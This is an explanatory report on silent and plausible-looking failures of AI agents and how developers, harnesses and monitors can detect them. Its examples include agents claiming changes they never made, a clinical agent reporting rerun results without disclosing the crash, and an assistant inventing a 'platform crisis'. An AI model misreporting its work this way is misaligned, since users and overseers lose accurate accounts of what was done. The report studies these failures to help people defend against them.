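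More specific instructions have worked better. In *When Tools Fail*, which introduced the ToolMaze benchmark, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) warned agents that tools might fail and described ways to recover. When a tool returned a wrong result once and then worked normally, these instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success from 5.75% to 27.75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 6.75% to 43.25%. Some of these wrong results, such as a negative number of items in stock, were easier to recognise than missing rows. Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, which reduced the models' use of wrong calculations from 40.2% to 30.4% and of wrong search results from 75.4% to 70.0%.

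### Results for newer models

Most of the models in the two main experiments are small or superseded, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. DeepSeek-V4, the most recent model, fabricated least.

The problem persists in larger and newer models, though. Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even with the warning, the models recovered from wrong results 37 percentage points less often than from explicit errors. Among the six models with downloadable weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary task success but only 5 points in recovery from faults.

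Yang and colleagues also gave altered search results to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four repeated the plausible wrong answer about half the time. They switched to the wrong answer in 33% to 40% of cases even when they had answered the question correctly without searching. These tests used altered web pages, so they are better evidence of how models treat wrong content than of how they treat missing rows.

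### Making missing data visible

Tools can prevent some of these errors by reporting how much they left out. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research agent whose search tool returned at most 20 documents. One request matched 4,772 documents, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)", so the agent could not detect that the other 4,752 existed. "Showing 20 of 4,772 matching documents" would have made it clear to both the agent and any monitor that the list was incomplete. The harness could then block any total based on an incomplete list.

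If a developer can't change the tool, the harness can count the rows another way. For a file, it can run a simple command to count the lines and compare the result with the number of rows the agent received. The count must not pass through the same faulty tool, which may cut it short too. A matching count doesn't show that the values are right, so checking for altered numbers requires a separate source, such as a published total.

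Users can ask for the number of rows behind each total. "Revenue was 32,000" looks complete, but "Revenue was 32,000, from 6 monthly records" would show anyone who had asked about a full year that months are missing. The harness should supply this number, as it should the list of a query's filters.

Developers can also run fault-injection tests on their own agents by making a tool return half its rows and comparing the answers with the known totals. The tests should include runs with intact data, because an agent that questions every result would otherwise appear to detect every fault.

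## What repeated runs and stated confidence reveal about errors

Row counts, independent totals and extra queries need information beyond the agent's reply, and users often don't have it. They can still run the agent again to see whether it gives the same answer, or ask it how confident it is. Both checks take little effort, but they rely on the model that may have made the mistake.

### When agreement is good evidence

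Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong in 10% of runs. A user runs it three times on each question and takes the majority answer, which is wrong when at least two runs are wrong. If the runs err independently, this happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they always err together, it happens 10% of the time, the same as with a single run.

Real agents probably fall between these extremes. For example, every run might give the same wrong answer on 5% of questions and err independently about 5.3% of the time on the rest. Each run would still be wrong 10% of the time overall.

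| How the three runs err | Majority answer is wrong | All three runs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Half of the errors are shared | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

Taking a majority vote over more runs reduces only the errors that the runs don't share. If each run is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of eleven runs would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. If all the runs shared half of those errors, the majority would still be wrong about 5% of the time.

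Runs can share an error because they use the same faulty tool, start from the same ambiguous question or reflect the same tendencies learned in training. For example, if a service ignores a filter, every run gets the same wrong count. Different models may also share errors. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that classical results on combining answers assume independent errors, whereas LLM agents often share training data and fail in correlated ways.

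### Repeated analyses of the same eye patients

A clinical study gives a detailed example of shared errors. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) made 27 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on public data from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The data cover 7,802 eyes (the abstract says patients) with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. An earlier study had published these data with its code, so the researchers could compare the agent's results with that study's.

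In nine of the runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received the aims of the earlier study, then wrote and carried out its own statistical plan. In the last nine, it received a detailed plan to follow. Each group had three separate runs in each of three versions of Claude (Chat, Code and Cowork).

Much of the agent's work was correct. It chose the right type of statistical model in all nine of its plans. Of the 18 analyses, 17 finished, and their survival estimates were nearly identical. For example, the median time for an eye to reach good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years. The agent almost always copied numbers accurately from its logs into its text. A clinician rated 8 of the 17 written summaries satisfactory on every criterion, while seven had a minor problem and two had serious ones.

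The table compares two other results with the published analysis. The *hazard ratio* measures how the rate of reaching good vision changes with initial eyesight. A value of 1.434 means the rate is about 43% higher for every five extra letters a patient could read on an eye chart at the start.

| Result | Published | Agent with aims only | Agent with a detailed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes included | 5,978 | 5,794 in seven runs, 5,978 in two | 5,978 in seven runs, 5,809 in one |
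| Hazard ratio | 1.434 | 1.075 per letter in five runs, 1.427 in two, 1.329 in one | About 1.43 in four runs, 1.22 to 1.26 in four |

Seven of the nine runs that started from the aims, including all six in Chat and Code, left out 184 eyes. Wu and colleagues traced the error in those six to a strict inequality in the code, like writing "more than 0" instead of "0 or more". A majority vote among the nine runs would have chosen the wrong number by seven to two. When the researchers asked the model about the published study without giving it any files, it gave the correct figure of 5,978, but its summaries reported the count from its own code. The omission did little harm here because the survival estimates and most hazard ratios were close to the correct values.

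Defining eligibility in the detailed plan corrected the count in all but one of the completed runs. But the agent then repeatedly made a different mistake by putting the number of injections back into the model, even though the plan included an instruction to leave it out and the reason for doing so. This lowered the hazard ratio substantially in some runs but not in others. A user who compared the runs would have noticed the disagreement, but a vote among them would have been tied four to four.

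Runs can also appear to disagree when they report almost the same result in different units. Five of the aims-only runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter, which is a less usual unit. Over five letters, that comes to about 1.44 (1.075^5), almost the same as 1.434.

Repeated runs are most useful for catching errors that occur in only one run. One run split the data into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which raised a measure of how well the model ranked outcomes from 0.749 to 0.867 and made the faulty model look better than the correct one. In the same run, the agent reported that patients with better initial eyesight kept good vision for a shorter time, the reverse of the published result, and confidently explained why. A second run would probably have exposed both errors.

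Reading the agent's plan was a poor substitute for checking its code. Two of the best plans led to two of the worst runs, while the least specific plan led to the correct number of eyes. One of those two poor runs crashed, and the agent reported results from a corrected rerun without disclosing the change.

The study covers one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned, so it can't show how often agents share errors in general. The published analysis is also an imperfect standard. Some differences from it are defensible, and Wu and colleagues found that it did not account for related measurements from the same patient and that several variables violated an assumption of its statistical model. None of the agent's original runs tested that assumption, but when the researchers later asked for such tests, the agent did them in 17 of 18 runs.

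### Abstaining when runs disagree

A system can use agreement to decide when to answer. Liu and colleagues, whose breakdown of query errors appeared earlier, tested a method that also promises a maximum error rate:

1. For each question, the model writes 50 database queries, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. The system runs the queries and groups those that return the same result.
3. It takes its answer from the largest group and uses that group's share as its confidence. If 40 of 50 usable queries return the same result, the confidence is 80%.
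4. Using a set of calibration questions with known answers, it finds the lowest confidence threshold that keeps wrong answers within the limit.
5. For new questions, it answers only if its confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise abstains.

The fourth step uses *conformal risk control*, a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a guarantee. For a limit of 10%, the threshold must satisfy

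(wrong answers + 1) ÷ (calibration questions + 1) ≤ 0.10

With 254 calibration questions, half of the 508 in the benchmark, the system can give at most 24 wrong answers, since (24 + 1) ÷ (254 + 1) is just under 10%. If a threshold of 70% produced 30 wrong answers and a threshold of 80% produced 24, the system would choose 80%.

The resulting certificate guarantees that, on average, the system will answer at most 10% of new questions wrongly. The 10% is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If the system answers only half of the questions, up to 20% of its answers could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

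The guarantee holds even if the 50 queries tend to share mistakes. The system sets the threshold by counting actual wrong answers, so if shared mistakes make agreement less informative, the threshold rises and the system abstains more often. However, the known answers to the calibration questions must be right, and the new questions must be *exchangeable* with the calibration questions, which roughly means that both come from the same source in the same way. For example, a threshold set on questions about sales has no guarantee for questions about patients.

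### Why a 10% limit allowed 17% to 20% errors

Liu and colleagues set the limit at 10% and used the benchmark's own database to decide which answers were right. They then asked two SQL experts to judge the distinct answers from two of the models, XiYan-32B and Kwai-32B. The experts could run the queries but could not see the reference queries or the automatic verdicts. They agreed on whether an answer was wrong for 97.9% of 1,028 items. The table shows the percentage of new questions the system answered wrongly, by each way of judging.

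| Who or what judged the answers | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own database | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| A test suite with many databases | 13.0 | 20.3 |
| Two SQL experts | 20.0 | 17.2 |

The system stayed within its error limit when judged by the standard used to calibrate it, but its error rate was about twice the limit when judged by experts. The experts left some questions undecided because the wording was unclear. Treating these questions differently changed the size of the gap, but it stayed above six percentage points in every case.

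One cause is that testing on a single database is lenient, and most of the wrong groupings described earlier passed. The researchers made small changes to reference queries, such as dropping a condition, and kept 832 altered queries that gave a different result on at least one database in the test suite. On the benchmark's own database, 7% of them passed as equivalent to the originals. Calibration that counts wrong answers as right makes the system seem safer than it is and sets its threshold too low.

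Faulty reference queries can make the system too lenient or too cautious. For example, one question asks for the weight of the youngest dog, but the reference query finds the youngest pet of any kind. An answer that repeats this mistake is marked correct, which lowers the threshold, while an answer based on the youngest dog can be marked wrong, which makes the system too cautious. For both models, the wrongly accepted answers had the larger effect overall.

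A stricter automatic test suite did not solve the problem, because it still compared answers with the faulty references. The experts agreed with only about 37% of its rejections. Compared with their verdicts, the suite underestimated XiYan-32B's error rate by 7 percentage points and overestimated Kwai-32B's by 3. When the researchers used the suite both to group the queries and to set the threshold, the error rate as judged by the experts fell by only 1.4 to 4.6 points and stayed above 10%.

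Writing more queries doesn't help either. Using 10 queries per question instead of 50 changed the gap between the results on the benchmark's database and on the test suite by less than one point. More queries give a more precise measure of agreement, but they can't correct the answers used for calibration.

A lower limit can also leave most questions unanswered. XiYan-32B answered only 5% of questions with a limit of 5%, but all of them with a limit of 15%. This is probably because many questions had the same very high level of agreement, so no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

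### How often agents repeat their failures

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency across a wider range of tasks. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service requests from τ-bench. For models where this was possible, they turned off the setting that adds randomness to the output.

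Their score for *outcome consistency* is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. A four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives updated average scores from 0.55 to 0.87. The February announcement, *New Paper*, reported a range of 30% to 75% because a faulty formula scored any task with mixed outcomes as 0. The update also blocked several ways agents could find the GAIA answers, including websites that hosted copies.

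An agent can be consistent without being accurate, because one that always fails is perfectly consistent. Princeton University's *Benchmark* reports GAIA results in which one agent succeeded in 79.2% of runs and another in 12.9%, yet both had a consistency score of 0.84.

The scores also give an estimate of how often failures repeat. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a success rate of 79.5% and a consistency score of 0.829. With five runs per task, these figures imply that about 10.7% of pairs of runs on the same task had different outcomes (0.625 × (1 − 0.829)). Since 20.5% of runs failed, both runs failed in about 15.2% of pairs (20.5 − 10.7 ÷ 2). So when one run failed, another run of the same task also failed about 74% of the time (15.2 ÷ 20.5), compared with 20.5% if failures had been independent. For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, the same calculation gives about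 66%, compared with 37% for independent failures.

A second run would therefore have succeeded after only about a quarter of GPT-5.5's failures on the airline tasks. Comparing the two runs might reveal more of the failures, since two failed runs can give different wrong answers. The one-quarter estimate is rough because it rests on only 26 tasks.

Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. On the tracker, scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Two traces can therefore look quite different even though the agent used the same tools and might have picked up the same fault from them.

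### How informative stated confidence is

Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. The agent could see its whole trace and was instructed to consider, among other things, whether it had encountered errors. This could help with explicit errors, but if a catalogue failed to apply the species filter and returned 260 liver samples, the agent would have little reason to lower its rating.

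The researchers scored these ratings in two ways. For the *calibration score*, they grouped answers with similar confidence, found the average gap between confidence and the actual success rate, and subtracted it from 1. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

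Discrimination matters more than calibration for detecting errors, and an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 answers right. If it always states 80% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but a user can't use its ratings to find the 20 wrong answers. If it instead states 95% for every right answer and 85% for every wrong one, its calibration score is only 0.79, but a user could find every mistake by checking the answers rated below 90%.

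On the tracker, average calibration scores range from 0.36 to 0.93, and newer models generally do better. Discrimination ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75 and has not improved as reliably. The table compares newer models with older ones from the same company. The Gemini results also appear in Princeton University's *Provider*, and the older OpenAI model's results come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

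| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | Airline | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | Airline | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash was much more accurate than its predecessor, and its confidence was closer to its success rate. But its confidence ratings were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This may be because newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder for them to recognise. GPT-5.5 improved on both measures, so the pattern does not hold for every new model.

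Stated confidence was least useful on the airline tasks, where the models were severely overconfident. For most models, keeping only the high-confidence answers worked no better than choosing answers at random. On GAIA, most models had a modest ability to identify their own failures, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

Faulty reference answers can also distort these measurements, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score for calibration and discrimination was 0.56 on the original tasks and 0.78 on the checked ones.

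Agreement between runs isn't clearly a better signal than stated confidence. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the share of runs in the largest group of matching answers had a discrimination of about 0.67 for XiYan-32B when answers were judged using the benchmark's own database. That is within the range for stated confidence on the tracker, though the comparison is loose because the tasks were different.

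### Getting more from repeated runs

Repeated runs are more informative if they are less likely to share mistakes. To count liver samples, a user could run one agent on the catalogue and another, built on a different company's model, on a separate database. If the catalogue is wrong, the second database matters more than the second model. Rewording the question may also help, because the wording affects what agents do. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, some models succeeded noticeably less often when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning.

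Comparing intermediate results also helps. In the clinical study, comparing the number of eyes in each run with the number in the detailed-plan runs would have revealed that some runs had left out 184 eyes. Comparing the survival estimates would not have revealed this, because they agreed almost perfectly. Comparing the model formulas with the plan would have shown which runs included the injection count, whether or not it changed the result.

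Some shared errors are easier to prevent than to detect. Wu and colleagues recommend stating every boundary explicitly, such as "70 letters or more" instead of "good vision". They also recommend naming the programming language and requiring specific diagnostic tests. Before the agent writes the code, a developer could ask it to list any boundary the instructions leave open.

Developers can measure how often their agent repeats the same wrong answer by running it several times on questions with expert-checked answers. If a second run repeats 80% of the first run's wrong answers, checking whether the two runs agree would miss 80% of the first run's errors. They can use the same questions to check whether answers with high stated confidence are right more often than the rest, and therefore whether a confidence threshold is worth using.

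## Eight weeks of incident records from one working agent

Most of the evidence in the previous sections comes from prepared tasks, often with prepared faults. These tests can't show how long an error lasts in everyday use or who eventually notices it. In June 2026, Wu, who coined the term "fail-plausible", published records that give some idea of both.

The records concern a personal assistant that Wu designed and runs on a single Mac. It answers messages on WhatsApp and Discord, runs about 40 scheduled jobs, and sends its owner digests based on about 1,100 notes. Its main model is Qwen3-235B. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 automated tests of its code and a daily audit with 827 more checks.

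Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator showed no problem. Wu says the failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, though the paper also describes a nine-hour outage. Before fixing anything, the operators had to reconstruct the timeline and trace the causes from the first fault to what the user saw.

The two operators were Wu and Anthropic's Claude. Claude helped build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper. They also classified the incidents, and nobody independent checked their labels. The reports are public, so outsiders can verify dates and counts, but the explanations are the builders' diagnoses.

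### Five classes of failure

Wu grouped the incidents by how the error escaped notice. In an earlier draft, Wu had grouped them by which part failed, but the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the computer or platform | 1, plus 6 minor events | A safeguard against slow programs used a command that macOS lacks, so every tool appeared to be unavailable |
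| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | The code identified each part of a model's output by its line number. When the model left out a line, users got messages with a separator mark as the title |
| Error swallowed or stripped of its cause | 5 | An evening digest failed for two days with the message "502: Bad Gateway". The real cause was a used-up free quota, but three programs in a row had dropped that detail |
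| Fabrication from polluted input | 4 | A model received a list of papers relevant to the owner's project and announced a software release that had never happened |
| Skipped step or blocked diagnosis | 8 | A new daily job passed its tests but never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The 60-day silence belongs to the last class. A backup to an external drive kept failing because macOS denied scheduled programs access to the drive. macOS also denied access to some of the tools the operators were using to investigate, so those tools returned nothing. An empty reading is as ambiguous as a database count of 0, but these were recorded as normal during the diagnosis. The operators ruled out six explanations before they found the denials in the operating system's log. Wu's tools now label blocked readings.

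None of the failing parts was complicated. Errors lasted longest in places that no test covered, such as the schedule, the operating system's permissions and the monitoring programs.

### How a malformed character became a "platform crisis"

In one of the four fabrication incidents, the assistant sent its owner an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. The crisis was invented, and it has no connection with the real cyberattack on the company in July 2026 that Willison (2026) describes. It came about as follows:

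1. A nightly job used a language model to pick out notable signals from about 290 notes. Some text copied from the web contained a malformed character.
2. The program that was writing a request to the model hit an error at that character and sent an incomplete request.
3. The receiving program rejected the request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The job printed this message on the same output channel as its results, and the program that had started the job saved everything on that channel.
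5. The store of signals therefore filled up with error messages.
6. In the next stage, a model had instructions to find connections among the signals. It received the error messages and wrote a confident industry analysis around them.
7. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

Wu suggests that platform trouble was the most likely story to fit a page of error codes. The most important fix was a few characters of code that sent log messages to a separate channel, so they could no longer mix with results.

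Wu compares fail-plausible errors like this one with *gray failure*, a term from cloud computing for a component that deteriorates while its monitors show it as healthy. Neither gives the observer any warning, but a fail-plausible error also gives the observer a convincing false report.

The other incidents in this class also began with bad input. In one, a monitoring program's alert ended up in the chat history. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for changing a Mac security setting. In another, a simple backup program produced the fabrication. It filled a weekly review with leftover headings after the model call failed, and the status file recorded that a model had written the review.

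Wu's main defence is therefore to clean up the model's input by keeping alerts out of the chat and labelling the source of each piece of text. Wu uses prompts that forbid invention only as a last resort. After Wu introduced these measures, the kinds of phrases they targeted, such as claims that one event necessarily led to another, fell by between 53% and 92% in one job. These figures only measure wording, so they don't show that the remaining claims were true.

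Comparing the digest with its input would have exposed the invented crisis, since the input contained no news. The error about the 260 liver samples was harder to catch because the false number was in the tool's reply. But the comparison is only possible if the system has kept the input.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu's reports divide the cause of each incident into three parts: the *trigger* that starts it, the *amplifier*, a design flaw that lets it spread, and the *concealer*, which keeps people from seeing it. In the invented crisis, the trigger was the malformed character and the amplifier was the shared output channel. The concealer was arguably the lack of any check for error messages among the stored signals.

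Distinguishing triggers, amplifiers and concealers helps developers choose what to repair. If Wu had only removed the malformed character, the next network fault would have put a different error message into the same store. Triggers are endless, but a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers, and its developers control them.

According to Wu, failures came back only after repairs that fixed just the trigger. In one case, the operators fixed a missing line of code in one script, and two days later an automated editing tool made the same mistake in eight others. Failures did not come back once the operators had written a program to scan all the code for the same kind of mistake, but the follow-up lasted at most about two months.

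### What found the errors

A person reading the assistant's messages noticed about 70% of the silent failures. Wu calls the shares qualitative, so the figure is a rough estimate. It also depends on an unusually attentive owner, who set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as an ordinary user would.

The paper quotes three of the remarks that led to a discovery: "this digest looks shallow", "why two windows?" and "didn't receive yesterday's analysis". All three are about a message that looked odd or never arrived. A wrong count in a well-written sentence is much harder to notice, so the 70% figure is weak evidence that people catch plausible errors. The study also leaves out any failure that nobody had noticed by the time it ended.

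Wu later added a daily job in which a language model criticises the previous day's messages. It found real problems, including a fabrication and two bugs in the job itself. It also wrongly flagged a complete message as cut off, because it had received only a sample of the text.

Partway through the study, the operators reviewed the first 15 incidents to see what the daily audit could have done about them.

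| Question about the audit | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Would it have prevented the incident, as it stood beforehand? | 0 of 15 |
| Would it have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Was the problem of a kind that no check had ever covered? | 12 of 15 |
| Do the checks added afterwards block the same kind of failure, at least by half? | 13 of 15 |

Wu concludes that an audit is "a regression engine, not a prediction engine", meaning that it stops known failures from returning but does not predict new ones. This is plausible, because a check can only test for something its author has thought of. But the 0 of 15 figure partly reflects how Wu chose the incidents. A failure that the audit caught early would not have become a silent incident, so the sample leaves out the audit's successes. And the 13 of 15 figure is the operators' assessment of their own repairs.

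### Checks that had tested nothing

Some of the audit's checks had never worked. Each check was a short piece of code in a settings file, and the audit program looked for that code under a particular field name. In 67 checks, the code was under a different name, so for months the program found nothing, ran an empty instruction, which can't fail, and recorded a pass.

The operators discovered the mistake when they added a new check, deliberately broke what it was meant to guard, and found that the check still passed. Wu calls this kind of deliberate breakage *sabotage validation*. It tests whether the check works, whereas the fault injection described earlier tests whether an agent notices a broken tool. Sabotage validation also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and always found it, because the phrase was in the check itself.

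*LeakBench* (2026), an audit of agents that build clinical prediction models, similarly tests its own checks on tampered records. In the current version, all 11 checks reject them.

A developer could test a row-count check for the revenue file in three steps:

1. Delete one row from a copy of the tool's reply, and confirm that the check fails.
2. Restore the row, and confirm that the check passes.
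3. Change an amount without deleting anything. The check should still pass, which is a reminder that it only detects missing rows.

How an audit reports its results also matters. An earlier version of Wu's audit counted only failed checks. Crashed checks had a different status, so the audit left them out and reported that all was well. A summary such as "827 checks: 760 passed, 0 failed, 67 did not run" would have prevented both mistakes, if the program treated an empty check as one that did not run. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, also recommends tying each result to the versions of the work and the checking program, and to the environment in which the check ran. Otherwise a pass may refer to an earlier version of the work.

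### Business tasks that only looked finished

One assistant's records can show how silent errors arise, but not how common they are elsewhere. Microsoft's ThinkingBox provides rates for a set of prepared office tasks. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, as the guest finds out at check-in.

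Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They wrote 507 tasks for five fictional organisations: a shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. A language model played the customer or employee and revealed details only when the agent asked. After each run, a program compared the final database with the one correct result. In 30 tasks, a language model also checked information the agent had to give the user. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times, starting from fresh records each time.

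To see how often failed runs look successful, Li and colleagues reexamined 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 had failed. In 81% of the failed runs, the agent ended the conversation normally and made at least one call that changes records. In 67% of the failed runs, the last tool reply also contained no explicit error.

These figures imply that looking finished was poor evidence of success. A run looked finished if it ended normally, included a call that changes records and had no final error. Of the failed runs, 53,697 looked finished, while only 41,827 runs succeeded. At least 56% of the runs that looked finished had therefore failed (53,697 ÷ 95,524, assuming every successful run also looked finished). The share is probably lower for the best models, since these 12 models succeeded in only 34% of runs overall.

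Of the failed runs, 78% left a wrong value in a database field, 43% made an unwanted change to the database, and 25% left out a required change. Some runs had several of these faults.

Many of the failures left signs earlier in the trace. On average across 14 models, 80% of failed runs contained a tool error, an unmet condition or a fruitless search from which the agent did not recover. In one run, a newly promoted bank employee with read-only access to a program asked for permission to edit its records. Because he still had the read-only access, the tool refused with the message "Employee already has access to this application". The agent told him, "I've updated your access accordingly." It should have removed the old permission first and opened a support ticket. The employee saw no error, but a search of the log for unresolved errors would have found one. The researchers counted every failed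 run that contained such a problem, whether or not it caused the failure.

The repeated runs also show which models fail on the same tasks every time.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
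| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 18 | 411 | 78 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 succeeded about equally often, but about 62% of Opus's failures were on tasks it never passed, compared with only 26% of GPT-5.4's. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was about 70%. Retrying would therefore fix many of GPT-5.4's failures but far fewer of Astra's.

A run fails if it misses any required change, even a minor one. In one failed run, the agent correctly looked up a customer's ticket and the customer replied, "Thanks, that solves it", but the agent had left out a required update. In 477 of the tasks, the grading doesn't cover what the agent tells the user, so a run that makes the right changes but describes them wrongly still counts as a success. The tasks are also synthetic and the simulated users always cooperate, so the rates don't apply directly to real offices.

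Microsoft advises developers to make agents verify the records before reporting success. A harness can do this more reliably by rereading the booking after each update and comparing it with the request that the agent sent. This would catch the empty field for special requests, but it would miss a change that was saved correctly to the wrong guest's booking.

### What a log has to contain

To find out later why an answer was wrong, an investigator needs more than the conversation. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an auditing system that saves everything the model received before each call, along with every tool definition, tool call and file change. The table lists what a useful log would contain and, for each entry, an error from this or an earlier section that it would help explain.

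| Entry | Error it helps to explain |
|---|---|
| The tools on offer, with their descriptions at the time | The agent counted donors when the user asked about samples |
| The chosen tool and its exact inputs | The agent filtered by "organism" when the service expected "species" |
| The raw reply, before any program shortens or rewrites it | The tool returned only some of the rows |
| The full text that the model received at each step | Error messages took the place of signals |
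| The model's name, its settings and the version of the prompt | Answers changed after an update |
| The final state of the records | The agent announced a refund that it never made |
| Each check, its version and its result, including "did not run" | 67 empty checks passed |
| Separate labels for an empty reply, a refused request and a missing entry | A blocked diagnostic tool seemed to report that all was normal |

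The log should record both the model the developer requested and the model the provider reports using, because a provider can change which model a name refers to. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* records both. *LeakBench* also compares them, but points out that this doesn't establish a fixed model version.

Failed calls belong in the log as well. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) recommends keeping errors, retries and human interventions along with the results, so that researchers can tell a scientific mistake from a technical failure. A full record also lets them regrade old runs by a better standard without rerunning them.

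Summaries are useful for searching, but they shouldn't replace the original record. Jarmak recommends leaving the original unaltered and writing summaries separately, because nobody can recover a detail that a rewrite has removed. Investigators also need to know that nobody has changed the log. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, states, "A log anyone can edit is not evidence." The agent should not be able to edit the log either.

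Even a complete log may not show that an answer is wrong, for example when a service has ignored a correctly named filter. The investigator then has to query the service again or check another source, and the data may have changed since the original query. Recording the time of each query and the version of the data makes that check easier.

### How many runs to review

Few organisations can afford to read every trace, so reviewers need a sample. If a share *p* of runs contains an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen runs include at least one is

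1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At an error rate of 2%, reviewing 150 runs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one error (1 − 0.98^150). If reviewers find no errors in 300 runs, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, by the same reasoning as for the decoy tests (0.99^300 is about 5%). This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free runs.

Finding an error takes a smaller sample than measuring how often errors occur. If reviewers find 3 errors in 150 runs, their best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 6%.

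All of this assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss half the errors, a true rate of 2% looks like 1%, and they need 300 runs instead of 150 for the same chance of noticing one. Finding no errors in 300 runs would then only put the true rate below about 2%. Before relying on a reviewer or an automated monitor, a developer can test it on runs with known errors to measure how many it misses. The test needs many of these runs. In Jarmak's example, a test set of 100 items that matches normal use contains only two defects. A single miss would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

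The sample also has to include runs that raised no alarm and drew no complaint, because those runs contain the silent errors. A random sample provides little information about rare kinds of work. If one tool appears in 5% of runs, a sample of 300 will contain only about 15 of them. Even if those 15 contain no errors, the tool's error rate could still be as high as about 18%.

Reviewers can avoid this problem by sampling rare and common runs separately, but they have to weight the results by each group's share of all runs. Suppose they review 150 runs with the rare tool and find 15 errors (10%), then review 150 other runs and find 3 (2%). Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 6%. But the rare tool accounts for only 5% of all runs, so the overall rate is about 2.4% (0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2%).

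For an assistant like Wu's, it would make sense to review at least one run of every scheduled job, because a random sample of mostly hourly jobs could easily miss a weekly job that always fails. No sample of runs can reveal a job that never ran, so the developer should also compare the list of scheduled jobs with the list of completed ones. The count should start again whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes, because 300 good runs before an update are weak evidence about the runs after it.

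### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for systems it classes as high-risk, for example in recruitment or credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and helping the organisations that use it to monitor its operation.

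Article 12 sets detailed minimum logging requirements only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

These duties were due to start for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

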